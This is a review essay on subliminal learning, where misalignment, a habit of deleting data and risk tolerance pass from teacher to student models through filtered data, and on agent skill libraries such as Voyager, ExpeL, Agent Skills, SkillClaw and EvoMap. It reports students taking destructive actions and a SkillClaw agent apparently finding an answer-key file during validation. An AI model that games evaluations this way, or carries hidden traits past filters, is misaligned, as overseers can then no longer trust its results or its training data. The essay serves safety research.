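In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found that a student model can pick up a teacher's traits from data that seems unrelated to them. In their main experiment, they told a model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything but numbers in the required format. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining answers, without the instruction about owls, and asked it in many different ways to name its favourite animal.

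A student model trained on numbers from a teacher model that favoured owls tended to name the owl as its favourite animal too. Nature Asia's press release on the research, *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), reports that students of GPT-4.1 teachers named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for students whose teacher had no favourite. This control is important because *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that training on numbers can shift a model's preferences even when the teacher has no preference to pass on.

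Cloud and colleagues repeated the owl experiment with a misaligned teacher, a model that gave harmful answers to ordinary questions, to test whether a harmful trait would also transfer. The student trained on this teacher's numbers became misaligned too, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. They also had a misaligned teacher write out its reasoning on maths problems and kept only the solutions that were correct and showed no sign of misalignment. Students trained on these solutions became misaligned, while students of ordinary teachers did not.

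The researchers read many of the examples that passed the filter and found no trace of the traits, and language models asked to look for them did no better. Transfer also seemed to depend on whether the teacher and student shared an origin, which is hard to explain if the numbers contained a readable message that the filter missed. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed a GPT-4.1 nano student but not one based on Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did affect each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint, a saved state of an earlier model.

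Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain this. In simplified form, suppose that teacher and student both start from weights θ₀, and that a small change d turns the starting model into the teacher. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jd, where the matrix J describes how each weight affects the output. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by ηJᵀJd, where η is the size of the step. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

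d · ηJᵀJd = η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

Because a squared length can't be negative, the student never moves away from the teacher, and it moves towards the teacher whenever their outputs differ. This is true for any input, whether numbers or essays about owls. If the student starts from different weights from the teacher, its J is different and the guarantee no longer holds.

The theorem covers a single small training step. It doesn't predict how much of a preference for owls a student will acquire after thousands of larger steps, or which traits it will acquire first. As a check in a simple case, the researchers trained a student to imitate a digit classifier without showing it any digits or any of the classifier's probabilities for digits, and the student still learned to recognise digits.

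Nature published the research in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. The 2025 summary said that teacher and student had to share a base model, but the new abstract also allows base models that are "behaviourally matched". It also recommends that safety evaluations examine the origins of models and their training data, as well as the models' behaviour. According to Nature Asia, the researchers acknowledge that favourite animals are simplistic traits and that they don't know how the numbers transmit them.

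### The dispute over LoRA

Two months later, Nief and colleagues argued that the whole effect was a by-product of LoRA. They trained Qwen2.5-7B students on 10,000 lists of numbers from a teacher model that favoured cats, and varied the LoRA rank. The untrained model mentioned cats in 9.5 per cent of its answers. The students did so in 39 per cent at rank 8, but in only 10.7 per cent at rank 2 and 1.2 per cent at rank 256. The effect peaked at other ranks for other animals, and disappeared with full fine-tuning.

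The researchers also found that the transfer of a preference from teacher to student depended on the system prompt, the instructions that tell a model what it is. They trained a student on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that told the student it was ChatGPT. When tested with the same prompt, the student chose wolves up to 97.9 per cent of the time. With Qwen's usual prompt, it chose them about 1 per cent of the time, less often than the untrained model. In another test, they applied the LoRA correction only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt, which restored most of the effect.

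*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), from the same month, also reported that full fine-tuning produced no subliminal learning, and proposed a mechanism. A steering vector is a direction that, when added to a model's internal activity, pushes its behaviour towards a trait. An instruction to love cats acts mostly like such a vector, and the student learns a similar one from the numbers. When the researchers undid the student's shift along that direction, more than half of the trait disappeared. The theory also predicts which traits will fail to transfer. For four of the 16 animals, the vector didn't change the original model's preferences, and students didn't acquire a preference for those animals.

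Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) answered the LoRA claim in November, in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. Nief's team had used one learning rate for every rank, although low ranks need much larger training steps. Feng and colleagues reproduced the peak at middle ranks, but it disappeared when they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank. Transfer was then strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank rose. With 25,800 lists of numbers, a student at rank 1 named the cat as its favourite animal 87 per cent of the time, against 3 per cent for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. Training many times on a small set of lists worked much less well than training on more lists.

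They hypothesise that a model with few constraints can memorise a small set of lists. Under this hypothesis, a low rank, a penalty on large changes or a lot of fresh data makes memorising harder, so the simplest way to fit the numbers may be to become a bit more like a cat lover. In early tests with more complicated traits, they explore whether a very low rank could be too restrictive.

Two other groups found the effect without LoRA. Tang and colleagues got it by fully fine-tuning a small model, Pythia-160M. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), students trained on numbers from a cat-loving teacher generated more pictures of cats, including students that were fully fine-tuned. So subliminal learning isn't a LoRA artefact, although LoRA makes it much easier to produce from a small dataset. The effect would matter even if Nief's team had been right, because, as they note, LoRA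 is common in commercial fine-tuning services. Their finding about prompts still stands. Feng's team used the same default prompt in training and testing, so their results don't show whether the preference would survive a change of prompt.

Tang and colleagues also weakened the claim that teacher and student must share a base model. They ran many training runs for each kind of pair and counted a run as a pass if the student's preference was stronger than in every control. When teacher and student had the same base model, 97 per cent of runs passed, with a typical gain of 35 percentage points. When they had started from different random weights and seen their training data in different orders, 19 per cent passed, with a typical gain of 0.8 points. Transfer between unrelated models therefore occurred but was usually tiny, and the strongest cases often came after training so long that the student's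 general command of language got worse.

A shared base model mattered less in on-policy distillation. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and a teacher built from the student's own base model had no consistent advantage over other teachers. On-policy distillation compares the teacher's and student's probabilities for each possible next word, including words such as "bear" that never appear in the text. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the comparison, transfer fell sharply.

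Researchers also have not settled what in the numbers carries a preference. Tang and colleagues counted how often a biased teacher began its answer with each number, then drew new lists at random with the same frequencies. In Pythia models, these random lists kept 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer, which means that much of the signal lay in how often the teacher used each number. In a second family, OLMo, they kept only 5 to 36 per cent.

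### Agents that learn to delete

Dang and colleagues tested whether agent distillation can pass on a more dangerous trait than a preference for owls: a habit of destroying files and other data. They fine-tuned a teacher on 150 tasks in which the right response was to delete something, such as a spammer's account. The teacher then planned 400 safe tasks, such as reading files and writing reports. The researchers discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained words such as "remove", "wipe" or "clean", and trained the student on the rest.

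The test used 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, in which the agent could delete something, archive it or flag it for review. The student was a version of Llama-3.1-8B. Its first real choice was destructive in 35.5 per cent of trials, compared with 1.2 per cent for the same model without the training.

Part of that gap comes from the format of the teacher's plans rather than its destructive habit. Its plans were about a dozen words long with a single tool call, while the untrained model wrote about 65 words and used several tools. A student that copies the short format commits to one action immediately, and sometimes that action is a deletion. To measure this effect, the researchers trained another teacher on the same 150 tasks in the same format, but replaced every destructive tool with a reversible one. Students of this *format-matched control* chose a destructive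 action first in 6.9 per cent of trials, so the habit accounts for about 29 of the 34 points.

The multi-turn test gives a cleaner comparison. The agent's tool calls ran in a simulated environment, and it could investigate a case before acting, with no effect on its score. The control students now chose a destructive action first in 4.9 per cent of episodes, about as rarely as the untrained model at 3.2 per cent, while the biased teacher's students did so in 24.9 per cent. By the end, the biased teacher's students had permanently destroyed something in 33.9 per cent of episodes, compared with 11.2 per cent for the format-matched control and 6.4 per cent for the untrained model.

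The results varied widely between training runs. The researchers trained three students with different seeds, which fix the random choices made in training, and these chose destruction first in 59.8, 8.8 and 37.8 per cent of trials. When they removed a single plan from the training data and retrained, the 8.8 per cent rose to 27.8. All three students chose destruction first much more often than the untrained model, so the direction of the effect is fairly secure, but another run could easily give half the average or nearly double it. The researchers trained the students with LoRA at rank 16 and didn't test full fine-tuning.

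The result on TerminalBench, a set of realistic command-line tasks, is much weaker and concerns a different habit. The teacher tended to use the command "chmod 777", which gives every user full permission to read, change and run a file. In 2 of 26 tasks (7.7 per cent), the student used it the first time it set permissions, while the untrained model never did. This was one run, and Dang and colleagues say they don't base their claim on it.

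The researchers couldn't find what carries the habit. The biased teacher's surviving plans were, if anything, milder than the control teacher's, so a student that copied the visible choices should have become more cautious. Another possible cause was the filter, which removed between 39 and 84 per cent of the biased teacher's plans and almost none of the controls'. The selection of surviving tasks could itself contain a signal, which nobody would find by reading the plans one at a time. But in larger models the filter kept most of the data and the habit still passed on. The researchers suggest that training may move the student's weights closer to the teacher's, much as in Cloud's theorem, and that models with similar weights may share habits that never appear in the text.

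When a task explicitly forbade deletion, the students obeyed at least 97 per cent of the time in nearly every configuration. The habit affected what they did when the instructions left the choice open.

### Teachers from other families

Dang and colleagues also trained a Qwen student on plans from a Llama teacher. Averaged over three seeds, the student chose destruction first in 25.5 per cent of trials, compared with 16.2 per cent for the untrained Qwen model. This is weak evidence for transfer between model families, because the seeds varied widely (35.4, 3.6 and 37.4 per cent) and one fell below the untrained model. The format-matched control used only Llama students, so some of the nine-point gain could come from the short format alone.

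*Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) gives stronger evidence that a student model can inherit its teacher's attitude to risk from answers unrelated to safety. Tang and Yen trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept risks to people when these stood in the way of a business goal, and another copy to avoid them. Both copies then answered science and reasoning questions unrelated to safety, and the researchers kept only the correct answers. They trained student models from several developers on these answers, then had the students make simulated business decisions. IBM's Granite-4.1-8B avoided the harmful option 28 per cent of the time after learning from the first teacher and 52 per cent after learning from the second. Mistral's Ministral-8B shifted the same way. The effect was weaker when the teachers were built from a Mistral model, and Granite hardly changed.

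The two teachers would have chosen different words at only about 2 per cent of the positions in their answers, often at ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". When Tang and Yen left these positions out of training, the gap between the two Granite students shrank from 23 points to under 10. Leaving out the same number of random positions didn't shrink it. Finding the positions requires both teachers, but a developer who suspects a hidden trait usually has only one.

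Other ways of cleaning the data have had mixed results. Weckbecker and colleagues tried to calculate which training examples had caused a preference and remove them. This worked quite well for a Qwen model's preference for dogs, much less well for elephants, and hardly at all for whole examples in some other models. Tang and Yen found that the effect remained after another model reworded the teacher's answers. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that a preference can pass through paraphrases whose content contradicts it.

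Changing the training may work better, but the evidence conflicts. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* describes a method that limits how far the student's probabilities can shift, most strictly at the start of training. The method greatly reduced unwanted traits and kept much of the improvement on the intended task. But Feng and colleagues found that penalties on change made transfer stronger. The two studies used different penalties on different schedules. Until somebody compares them directly, developers can't assume that limiting change makes training safer.

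Safety training after distillation doesn't fully solve the problem either. When Tang and Yen trained the students on examples of safe behaviour, the students became less careful. Preference optimisation, which rewards the better of two answers, made them more careful, but students of the harm-accepting teacher still avoided harm less often than students of the unmodified teacher given the same training.

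## Language agents write down what they learn and share it as skills, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 developers could not train the strongest language models, such as GPT-4, because they had no access to the weights and could only send the models text. An agent built on one of these models could still learn from experience by saving its lessons outside the model and loading them for later tasks. Researchers tried saving programs, advice and step-by-step routines. In late 2025 Anthropic introduced skills, a simple format for such know-how that agents from dozens of companies can now load.

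### Voyager's library of code

In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built an agent that played Minecraft, a game where players gather materials and craft tools. GPT-4 proposed a task suited to what the agent could already do, then wrote a JavaScript program to carry it out. It revised the program using error messages and feedback from the game, such as a report that seven iron ingots were missing. When a separate copy of GPT-4 confirmed that the task was complete, the agent stored the program in its library. If the agent was still stuck after four rounds, it tried a different task.

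The library indexed each program by an *embedding* of its short description. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For a new task, the agent drafted a rough plan, compared the plan's embedding with those in the library, and retrieved the five closest programs. New programs could call old ones, so the agent could build complicated skills from simple ones.

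To test the library, the researchers put the agent in a new world with an empty inventory and gave it four unfamiliar tasks, such as making a compass, with three attempts at each. It succeeded all 12 times, in an average of 18 to 21 rounds of prompting per task. A version without the library succeeded 11 times but took 26 to 36 rounds. AutoGPT, a different agent program, failed all 12 attempts by itself but succeeded in 4 when given the library. This is an early case of one agent inheriting strategies from another, although both agents used GPT-4 and the same commands for controlling the game, which made the code easy to transfer.

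### Lessons and workflows in words

Two months before Voyager, *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) had an agent write notes to itself. After failing a task, the agent read the record of its attempt, wrote down what it should have done differently, and tried the same task again with the note in its context. In AlfWorld, a text simulation of household chores, it completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 rounds, while an agent that retried without notes stopped improving after six or seven rounds.

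A Reflexion agent usually kept only one to three notes and put all of them in its context, so it needed no search. On questions that required reasoning over several documents, agents with written reflections scored 8 percentage points higher than agents that could only reread their most recent attempt. But a note about which drawers don't contain the spatula helps only an agent looking for the same spatula, so it hardly counts as a strategy.

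In *ExpeL*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2023) wanted lessons that would carry over to new tasks. Their agent first attempted a set of practice tasks, retrying its failures as in Reflexion. A model then compared failed and successful attempts at the same task, looked for habits shared by successful attempts at different tasks, and kept a list of lessons. It could add a lesson, edit one, or vote one up or down. A new lesson started with two points, gained one for each upvote or edit, and lost one for each downvote. The software deleted any lesson that reached zero. Voting was a safeguard because even successful attempts contain mistakes, which the model could record as good practice.

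On a new task, the ExpeL agent received the whole list of lessons, along with the successful attempts at the most similar practice tasks. Any agent that reads English could use such a list. Zhao and colleagues also adapted lessons from one set of tasks to another, using a few examples of the new tasks, and found that the adapted lessons helped there too.

*Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) stored routines for using websites. The model extracts a more general routine for searching for a product from a request to buy dry cat food on Amazon, replacing "dry cat food" with a blank. Each step of the routine describes the state of the page, the reasoning and the action to take. The system keeps a separate collection of routines for each website and loads the whole collection when the agent works on that site. Routines can build on one another. After learning to find a place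 by name on a map site, the agent extended that routine to look up the place's postcode.

GPT-4 with these workflows completed 35.5 per cent of the 812 tasks in WebArena, a test on five websites. The best earlier agent without human help completed 23.5 per cent, or 15.0 per cent when it received web pages in the same form as the new agent. An agent with 14 workflows that experts had written for the test completed 33.0 per cent. Another agent could use the stored workflows on the same websites if it had the same set of actions and nobody had redesigned the pages.

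*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with newer models and found a much smaller gain. Workflows raised success on WebArena from 40.5 to 44.1 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but lowered it from 41.7 to 40.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Ouyang's team instead stored short pieces of advice, each with a title and a one-sentence description, and left out details such as which button to click. Before each task, the agent compares embeddings to find the most similar earlier tasks and retrieves the advice stored from them. This raised success by 8.3 percentage points with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 7.2 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.6 with Claude.

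Part of the improvement came from advice based on failures. On shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 39.0 per cent of the time without memory, 46.5 per cent with advice from successful attempts, and 49.7 per cent with advice from both successes and failures. But adding failures to the workflow system lowered its success rate from 44.4 to 42.2 per cent, presumably because copying a failed routine step by step repeats its mistakes.

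Ouyang and colleagues argue that general advice also transfers better, citing tasks that involve several websites. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed three of the 29 tasks (10.3 per cent) without memory, one (3.4 per cent) with workflows and four (13.8 per cent) with ReasoningBank. These counts are far too small to settle whether general advice transfers better. The agents also learned from their own attempts, so the results measure the value of memory but not how much someone else's agent would gain from the same advice.

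### From an attempt to a stored strategy

Experience libraries differ in what they store, but most of them work in roughly the same way. Suppose a shop's agent has to find the total of a customer's latest order:

1. **Record.** The system saves the request, each action the agent takes and what happens as a result. The agent opens the orders page, reads the top row, notices that the list starts with the oldest order, and sorts it by date.
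2. **Judge.** A program or a model decides whether the attempt succeeded.
3. **Extract.** A model turns the record into something reusable, here "check how a list is sorted before reading the first row". It should leave out the customer's name and the order number.
4. **Store.** The system files the lesson with a description or an embedding, so that an agent can find it later.
5. **Retrieve.** When a similar task comes up, the system puts the lesson in the agent's context.
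6. **Revise.** Later attempts confirm the lesson, correct it or lead to its removal. ExpeL does this by voting, while ReasoningBank simply keeps adding new items.

The judging step is a weak point, because on most real tasks nobody supplies the right answer. Ouyang and colleagues used a model as the judge, and it was correct 72.7 per cent of the time on the shopping tasks. If it is equally accurate on successes and failures, and the agent succeeds at half its tasks, about 73 per cent of the attempts marked as successes really succeeded. If the agent succeeds at only one task in five, that share falls to 40 per cent, so most of the strategies it saves as successful come from failed attempts.

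Wrong labels did surprisingly little harm in the experiment. The researchers simulated judges of different accuracy and found similar results for those that were right 70 to 90 per cent of the time. But the agent succeeded at about half of those tasks, and wrong labels would be more common on harder ones.

*Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (2026) points out that in Voyager, Agent Workflow Memory, ExpeL and Reflexion, a language model still decides every step after it receives the stored text or code. The inherited strategy may shorten the job, but running the model still costs money, and the model can ignore or misread the strategy.

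### A formal definition of a skill

By 2026 researchers and companies called many of these stored strategies skills. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 65 papers, define a skill as

S = (C, π, T, R)

Let O be the set of things the agent can observe, G its possible goals, H the history of the job so far, and A the basic actions it can take. The four parts are then:

- C: O × G → {0, 1} is the *applicability condition*. It gives 1 if the skill suits the situation and the goal, and 0 if it doesn't.
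- π: O × H → A ∪ Σ is the *policy*, which chooses what to do next. Σ is the library of skills, so a skill can call another skill as well as take a basic action.
- T: O × H × G → {0, 1} is the *termination condition*. It gives 1 when the skill should stop, whether or not it has succeeded.
- R = (name, params, returns) is the *interface*: what the skill is called, what information it needs, and what it gives back.

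One example is the strategy of retrying a request that has timed out. C is 1 if the last request timed out and repeating it is harmless. It should be 0 for a payment request, because the first attempt may have gone through and a retry could charge the customer twice. π retries after waiting one second, then two, then four. T is 1 once a reply arrives or the third retry fails. R specifies the name "retry-request", the input, which is the request to repeat, and the output, which is either the reply or an error.

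Jiang and colleagues explain why each part is needed by removing it. Without C, an agent can't tell when the skill applies. Without T, the caller can't tell when to continue, and without R it has no way to call the skill. Without π, only a label remains. The scheme closely follows the "options" framework from reinforcement learning, mainly adding an interface to that framework's starting condition, policy and stopping condition.

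The definition excludes tools, which perform one fixed operation; plans, which serve a single job; and ordinary memories, which record what happened without explaining how to act. Reflexion's notes about one particular room don't qualify as skills, while Voyager's programs nearly do.

### Anthropic's Agent Skills format

Most skills in circulation are much less formal. A skill in the Agent Skills format, which Anthropic launched in October 2025, is a folder with a text file named SKILL.md. According to Agent Skills' *Specification*, the file must begin with a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024. The instructions after that can take any form. The folder can also hold scripts, reference documents and templates.

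The description serves as C. It should explain what the skill does and when to use it, in words likely to match a request. The specification's example of a good description lists extracting text from PDFs, filling in forms and merging files, and its example of a poor one is "Helps with PDFs." The instructions and scripts make up π. The format has no field for T or for the inputs and outputs in R, so writers who want to specify them have to do so in the instructions.

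An agent with hundreds of skills can't keep them all in its context, so the format has agents load them in stages. When a session starts, the agent loads only the names and descriptions, at about 100 tokens per skill. If a skill seems relevant, the agent loads its instructions, which should take up fewer than 5,000 tokens. It opens other files only when it needs them. For 200 skills, the names and descriptions take up about 20,000 tokens, while the full instructions could take up a million.

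Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* illustrates this process with a skill for handling PDFs. When a user asks Claude to fill in a form, Claude sees from the skill's description that it applies, then reads SKILL.md and the separate file about forms that SKILL.md refers to. Claude can then list the form's fields by running a Python script in the folder, which works the same way every time and doesn't require loading its code or the PDF into context.

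Anthropic suggests asking Claude to write its successful methods and common mistakes into a skill after a job. Another agent that loads that skill inherits a strategy in the sense used here. But people write many skills themselves, and an agent that loads one of those is learning from a person. The format doesn't distinguish the two, and it doesn't require writers to record a skill's author, its version or the skill it was copied from, though they can.

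Skills are mostly plain text, so other companies found them easy to adopt. Within weeks of the launch, developers had published thousands of skills and written software to load them into rival coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex. Anthropic made the format an open standard in December 2025. On 22 October 2026, the company gave the standard, along with its name, logo and website, to the Agentic AI Foundation, which Anthropic, Block and OpenAI had founded under the Linux Foundation in 2025.

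Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026) reports that more than 70 agent platforms support the format, including ChatGPT, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, and that people have published 1 million skills and installed them nearly 280 million times. According to Jones's *Agent Skills*, a post on the foundation's website, the 1 million skills are all from one registry, skills.sh, and the 280 million installations are of those skills. The skill and installation counts therefore leave out skills that companies share internally. They also don't measure how often agents used the skills, whether the skills helped, or how many of them record something an agent learned.

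Jones's examples of sharing within companies mostly involve people. Block's engineers share hundreds of skills, which they use with Claude, Codex and other agents. At BetterFutureLabs, when a review catches a recurring problem that the company's code-review skill missed, the team updates the skill and sends the new version to everyone. Brainlabs has people check each skill before distributing it. Public registries are riskier. Anthropic advises users to install skills only from trusted sources and, if in doubt, to read the files first.

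Engineers from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies now maintain the standard as individuals. The specification had no version number when it changed hands, so developers couldn't say exactly which rules their software followed. According to KIberblick's *Agent Skills wechseln zur Linux Foundation* (2026), Anthropic has proposed numbered releases, security guidance and a formal process for suggesting changes.

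### What MCP and A2A carry

The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) also hosts the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which carries messages between agents. Through MCP, an agent gets a list of tools, with a description of each and the inputs it needs, and can then call them and receive the results.

Suppose a company connects its agent to a sales database through MCP. The agent can run queries, but it doesn't know that it has to exclude cancelled orders from the orders table to get the right total. Another agent in the company learned this last month after reporting the wrong figure. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills*, call this missing know-how the "procedural gap". An agent can have access to a tool without knowing when to use it, how to combine it with other tools, what to do if it fails or how to check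 the result. Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* (2026) makes the same case for skills, arguing that MCP had become the standard way to connect agents, but they still didn't always have the expertise for real work.

If the new agent uses A2A to ask the experienced one for the total, it gets the right figure but, as with a delegated timeout, doesn't learn the method. Either protocol could carry the lesson, in a tool's description or in a message, but other software has to write it down, save it and find it later.

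### SkillClaw

In most of these systems, a lesson reaches other users only if somebody publishes it. *SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) automates the whole process for users of OpenClaw, a popular open agent program. It collects records of many users' sessions, revises a shared set of skills every night, and sends the new versions to everybody's agents.

During the day, the system records each request, the agent's actions, any errors and the final answer. It keeps the whole sequence because many failures come from problems such as a badly formatted command, which the final answer doesn't reveal. In the evening, it groups the sessions by the skills they used. If a skill worked for one user and failed for another, the difference between their sessions may show where the skill fails.

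A model that Ma's team calls the evolver then reads each group. It can revise the skill, create a new one or change nothing. It uses successful sessions to decide which parts to keep and failed ones to decide what to fix. It also checks sessions that used no skill for procedures that agents keep working out from scratch.

The system tests each revised skill against the old version before anyone receives it, running relevant tasks from that day on users' idle computers. A model compares the results, and the new version replaces the old one only if it does better. Ma and colleagues conclude that the shared set of skills "does not degrade over time".

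They tested the system with eight simulated users over six days, on tasks from a benchmark called WildClawBench. The same model, Qwen3-Max, ran the agents, revised the skills and judged the revisions. Scores rose in all four of the categories they reported:

| Category | Day 1 | Day 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Social interaction | 54.0% | 60.3% |
| Search and retrieval | 22.7% | 34.5% |
| Creative synthesis | 11.6% | 21.8% |
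| Safety and alignment | 24.0% | 32.0% |

The nightly records make these gains less convincing. The safety score stayed at 24 per cent after three nights of accepted revisions, then rose to 32 after a night when the system only retested the same skills. The search score rose from 30.0 to 34.5 after a night without any new text. So the whole safety gain and more than a third of the search gain came from retesting unchanged skills. The remaining increases, of about 6 to 10 points, are similar in size to these chance changes.

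Keeping the best result so far makes such gains likely. Suppose a set of skills scores 24 on average, with a standard deviation of 4 between tests. The best of six tests would average about 29, even if the skills didn't change. The rule stops the recorded score from falling, but the skills themselves can still get worse.

The validation step at least makes the system selective. Across the four categories, the validator considered new or revised skills 19 times and accepted them 6 times. Most of the accepted changes were mundane, such as checking that a file exists before reading it, or saving work in another form when the agent lacks permission to upload it.

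A smaller test shows more clearly what a skill can fix. On three requests that the researchers designed around common failures, one round of revision raised the average score from 30.4 to 72.5 per cent. The score for saving a report rose from 28.3 to 100 per cent, because the agent had only lacked details such as the right folder and format. The score for working out deadlines from messages, which depends more on judgement, rose only from 41.1 to 48.0 per cent.

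None of these results isolates the benefit of pooling, because the main comparison is between later days and the first day, not between eight users who share their experience and eight whose agents each learn alone. Every agent also used the same model, so the results don't address the harder problem of writing a skill that works for a different model.

One of the paper's success stories is a little worrying because the agent may have found the answer key. The agent had to detect objects in images using unfamiliar software, and it failed because some files weren't where it expected them. The revised skill included a step to search nearby folders, where the agent found useful files, including one named "gt_boxes.json". In computer vision, "gt" usually stands for "ground truth", meaning the correct answers. Ma and colleagues present the case as an example of robustness and don't discuss whether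 the agent had found the answers. If it had, the skill would have scored well in validation, and the system would have sent it to every user the next morning.

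## The Genome Evolution Protocol, from February 2026

EvoMap designed its Genome Evolution Protocol (GEP) for agents whose owners have no connection with one another, whereas SkillClaw serves people who all use the same agent program. Each agent keeps its own store of strategies and chooses what to publish and what to fetch. EvoMap's Hub ranks what they publish.

EvoMap argues for the protocol by saying that agents keep paying to solve problems that other agents have already solved. According to its *AI Agent Integration Guide*, 100 agents that learn separately spend about $10,000 on redundant trial and error, and sharing cuts this to a few hundred dollars. EvoMap gives no calculation, but the figures fit a case where the first agent pays $100 to solve a problem and the other 99 each pay $2 to find and apply its solution, for a total of $298. This assumes that all 100 agents have the same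 problem and that the solution works for all of them. If it fails for half of the 99 and they have to solve the problem themselves, the total rises to more than $5,000.

Agents take part through a client program called Evolver. Its documentation, EvoMap's *Evolver* (2026), dates the first release to 1 February 2026. Evolver also works offline, so an agent can build strategies for its own use without contacting the Hub. The program began as open source. After accusing another project of copying its design without credit, EvoMap now plans to restrict the licence of future versions. EvoMap already obfuscates the core modules it distributes, so outsiders can't easily check how the client chooses between strategies.

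### Genes, Capsules and EvolutionEvents

GEP splits a learned strategy into two records. A *Gene* is a short template for a class of tasks that states when to use it, what limits to respect and how to check the result. A *Capsule* is a concrete solution produced under a Gene. For timeouts, the Gene gives the general method of retrying with growing pauses, and the Capsule describes the change that added retries to one program. A third record, the *EvolutionEvent*, logs how the agent arrived at the solution.

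These are the main fields, with examples for the timeout fix:

| Record | Field | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gene | Category: repair, optimise or innovate | Repair |
| Gene | Signals that call for it | TimeoutError |
| Gene | Summary | Retry with growing pauses |
| Gene | Strategy: the steps to follow | Find the request, add a limited retry |
| Gene | Constraints | Change at most 20 files |
| Gene | Validation: commands that must succeed | Run the retry test |
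| Capsule | Trigger | TimeoutError |
| Capsule | The Gene it came from | The Gene's identifier |
| Capsule | Summary of the change | Limited retry and connection pooling |
| Capsule | Confidence, from 0 to 1 | 0.85 |
| Capsule | "Blast radius": files and lines changed | 1 file, 10 lines |
| Capsule | Outcome | Success, 0.85 |
| Capsule | Successes in a row | 3 |
| Capsule | Environment | Linux, x64 processor |

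Wang and colleagues, in EvoMap's own paper on Genes, write a Gene as

g = (m, u, π, α, c, v)

Here m is the matching signals, u the summary, π the steps, α a list of mistakes to avoid, c the constraints and v the checks. In the formal definition of a skill, S = (C, π, T, R), m corresponds to the applicability condition C. An agent can use the checks in v to see whether the job succeeded, but that is only part of knowing when to stop (T). A Gene has no equivalent of the interface R.

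The rules for publishing are looser than this formula. In the integration guide, a Gene must have a category, at least one signal, a summary of at least ten characters and an identifier. Validation commands are optional, and the list of fields doesn't include the steps of the strategy. The guide's sample Capsule contains only a 57-character summary of the repair, not the repair itself. An agent that fetched it would learn that retries had worked before, but would have to write the code itself. In another document, EvoMap requires a Capsule to include at least 50 characters of code, steps or other content.

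### From a timeout to a stored Capsule

Suppose an agent's job fails with a timeout. Evolver scans the agent's logs and reduces them to *signals*, short labels such as "timeout" or "exception". It also turns each error message into a standard signature, so similar errors can match even if their wording differs.

Next, Evolver looks for a match in the agent's own store. According to Mintlify's *Protocol Overview*, a Gene scores higher the more of its signals match. A Capsule also gets a boost equal to its confidence multiplied by its success streak. The timeout Capsule's boost is 0.85 × 3, or 2.55, while a rival with a reported confidence of 0.95 and a reported streak of ten gets 9.5. A Gene or Capsule also scores higher if the agent has used it successfully before. Ye and colleagues say an agent that finds nothing suitable in its own store queries the Hub, and works out a new solution only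 if the Hub has nothing suitable either.

In this case Evolver picks a repair Gene for timeouts and writes a prompt that contains the Gene and its limits. The agent's model, not Evolver, then edits the code, here changing ten lines in one file. Some folders are always off limits, including the one where Git, a version-control program, keeps the project's history.

Evolver then runs the Gene's validation commands. It accepts only commands that start with node, npm or npx, which are tools for running JavaScript, and rejects commands that chain several programs together. It stops any command still running after 180 seconds. These rules do little to limit what a command does once it starts, because a script run by node can read files, delete them or contact other computers unless something else prevents it.

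If any command fails, Evolver uses Git to restore the old code. If they all succeed, it stores the change as a Capsule and writes an EvolutionEvent. In EvoMap's guide, the event for the timeout fix records which Gene the agent used, that it was attempting a repair, and that it tried three changes over five cycles. Wang and colleagues call the six stages of this loop scan, signal, intent, mutate, validate and solidify.

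An event can also name the event it followed from, so in principle an investigator could trace a faulty strategy back through its earlier versions. But agents don't have to publish their events, and hardly any do. Ye and colleagues' snapshot of the Hub from February and March 2026 contained 792,481 Capsules and 95 EvolutionEvents.

### Identifiers computed from content

Before publishing a record, the client computes its identifier. It leaves out the identifier field, puts the remaining fields in a fixed order, writes them as a single string and applies SHA-256, a function that turns any text into a 64-digit hexadecimal number. The order is fixed because the same fields in a different order would give a different number. The Hub repeats the calculation and rejects the record if the result doesn't match.

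Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share an identifier, so a receiver can check that it has the exact text the publisher uploaded. Because the Capsule refers to its Gene by identifier, nobody can replace the Gene with a different one without being detected. But a valid identifier doesn't show that anything in the record is true, since a Capsule with a false count of 100 successes would also have one.

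EvoMap also promises that the same solution always gets the same identifier, whoever publishes it, so that the Hub can detect duplicates. But EvoMap's sample code includes the publisher's name in the text it hashes, so two publishers would get different identifiers. Even without the name, two agents that found the same timeout fix would almost certainly report different confidence levels or success streaks, so their identifiers would still differ.

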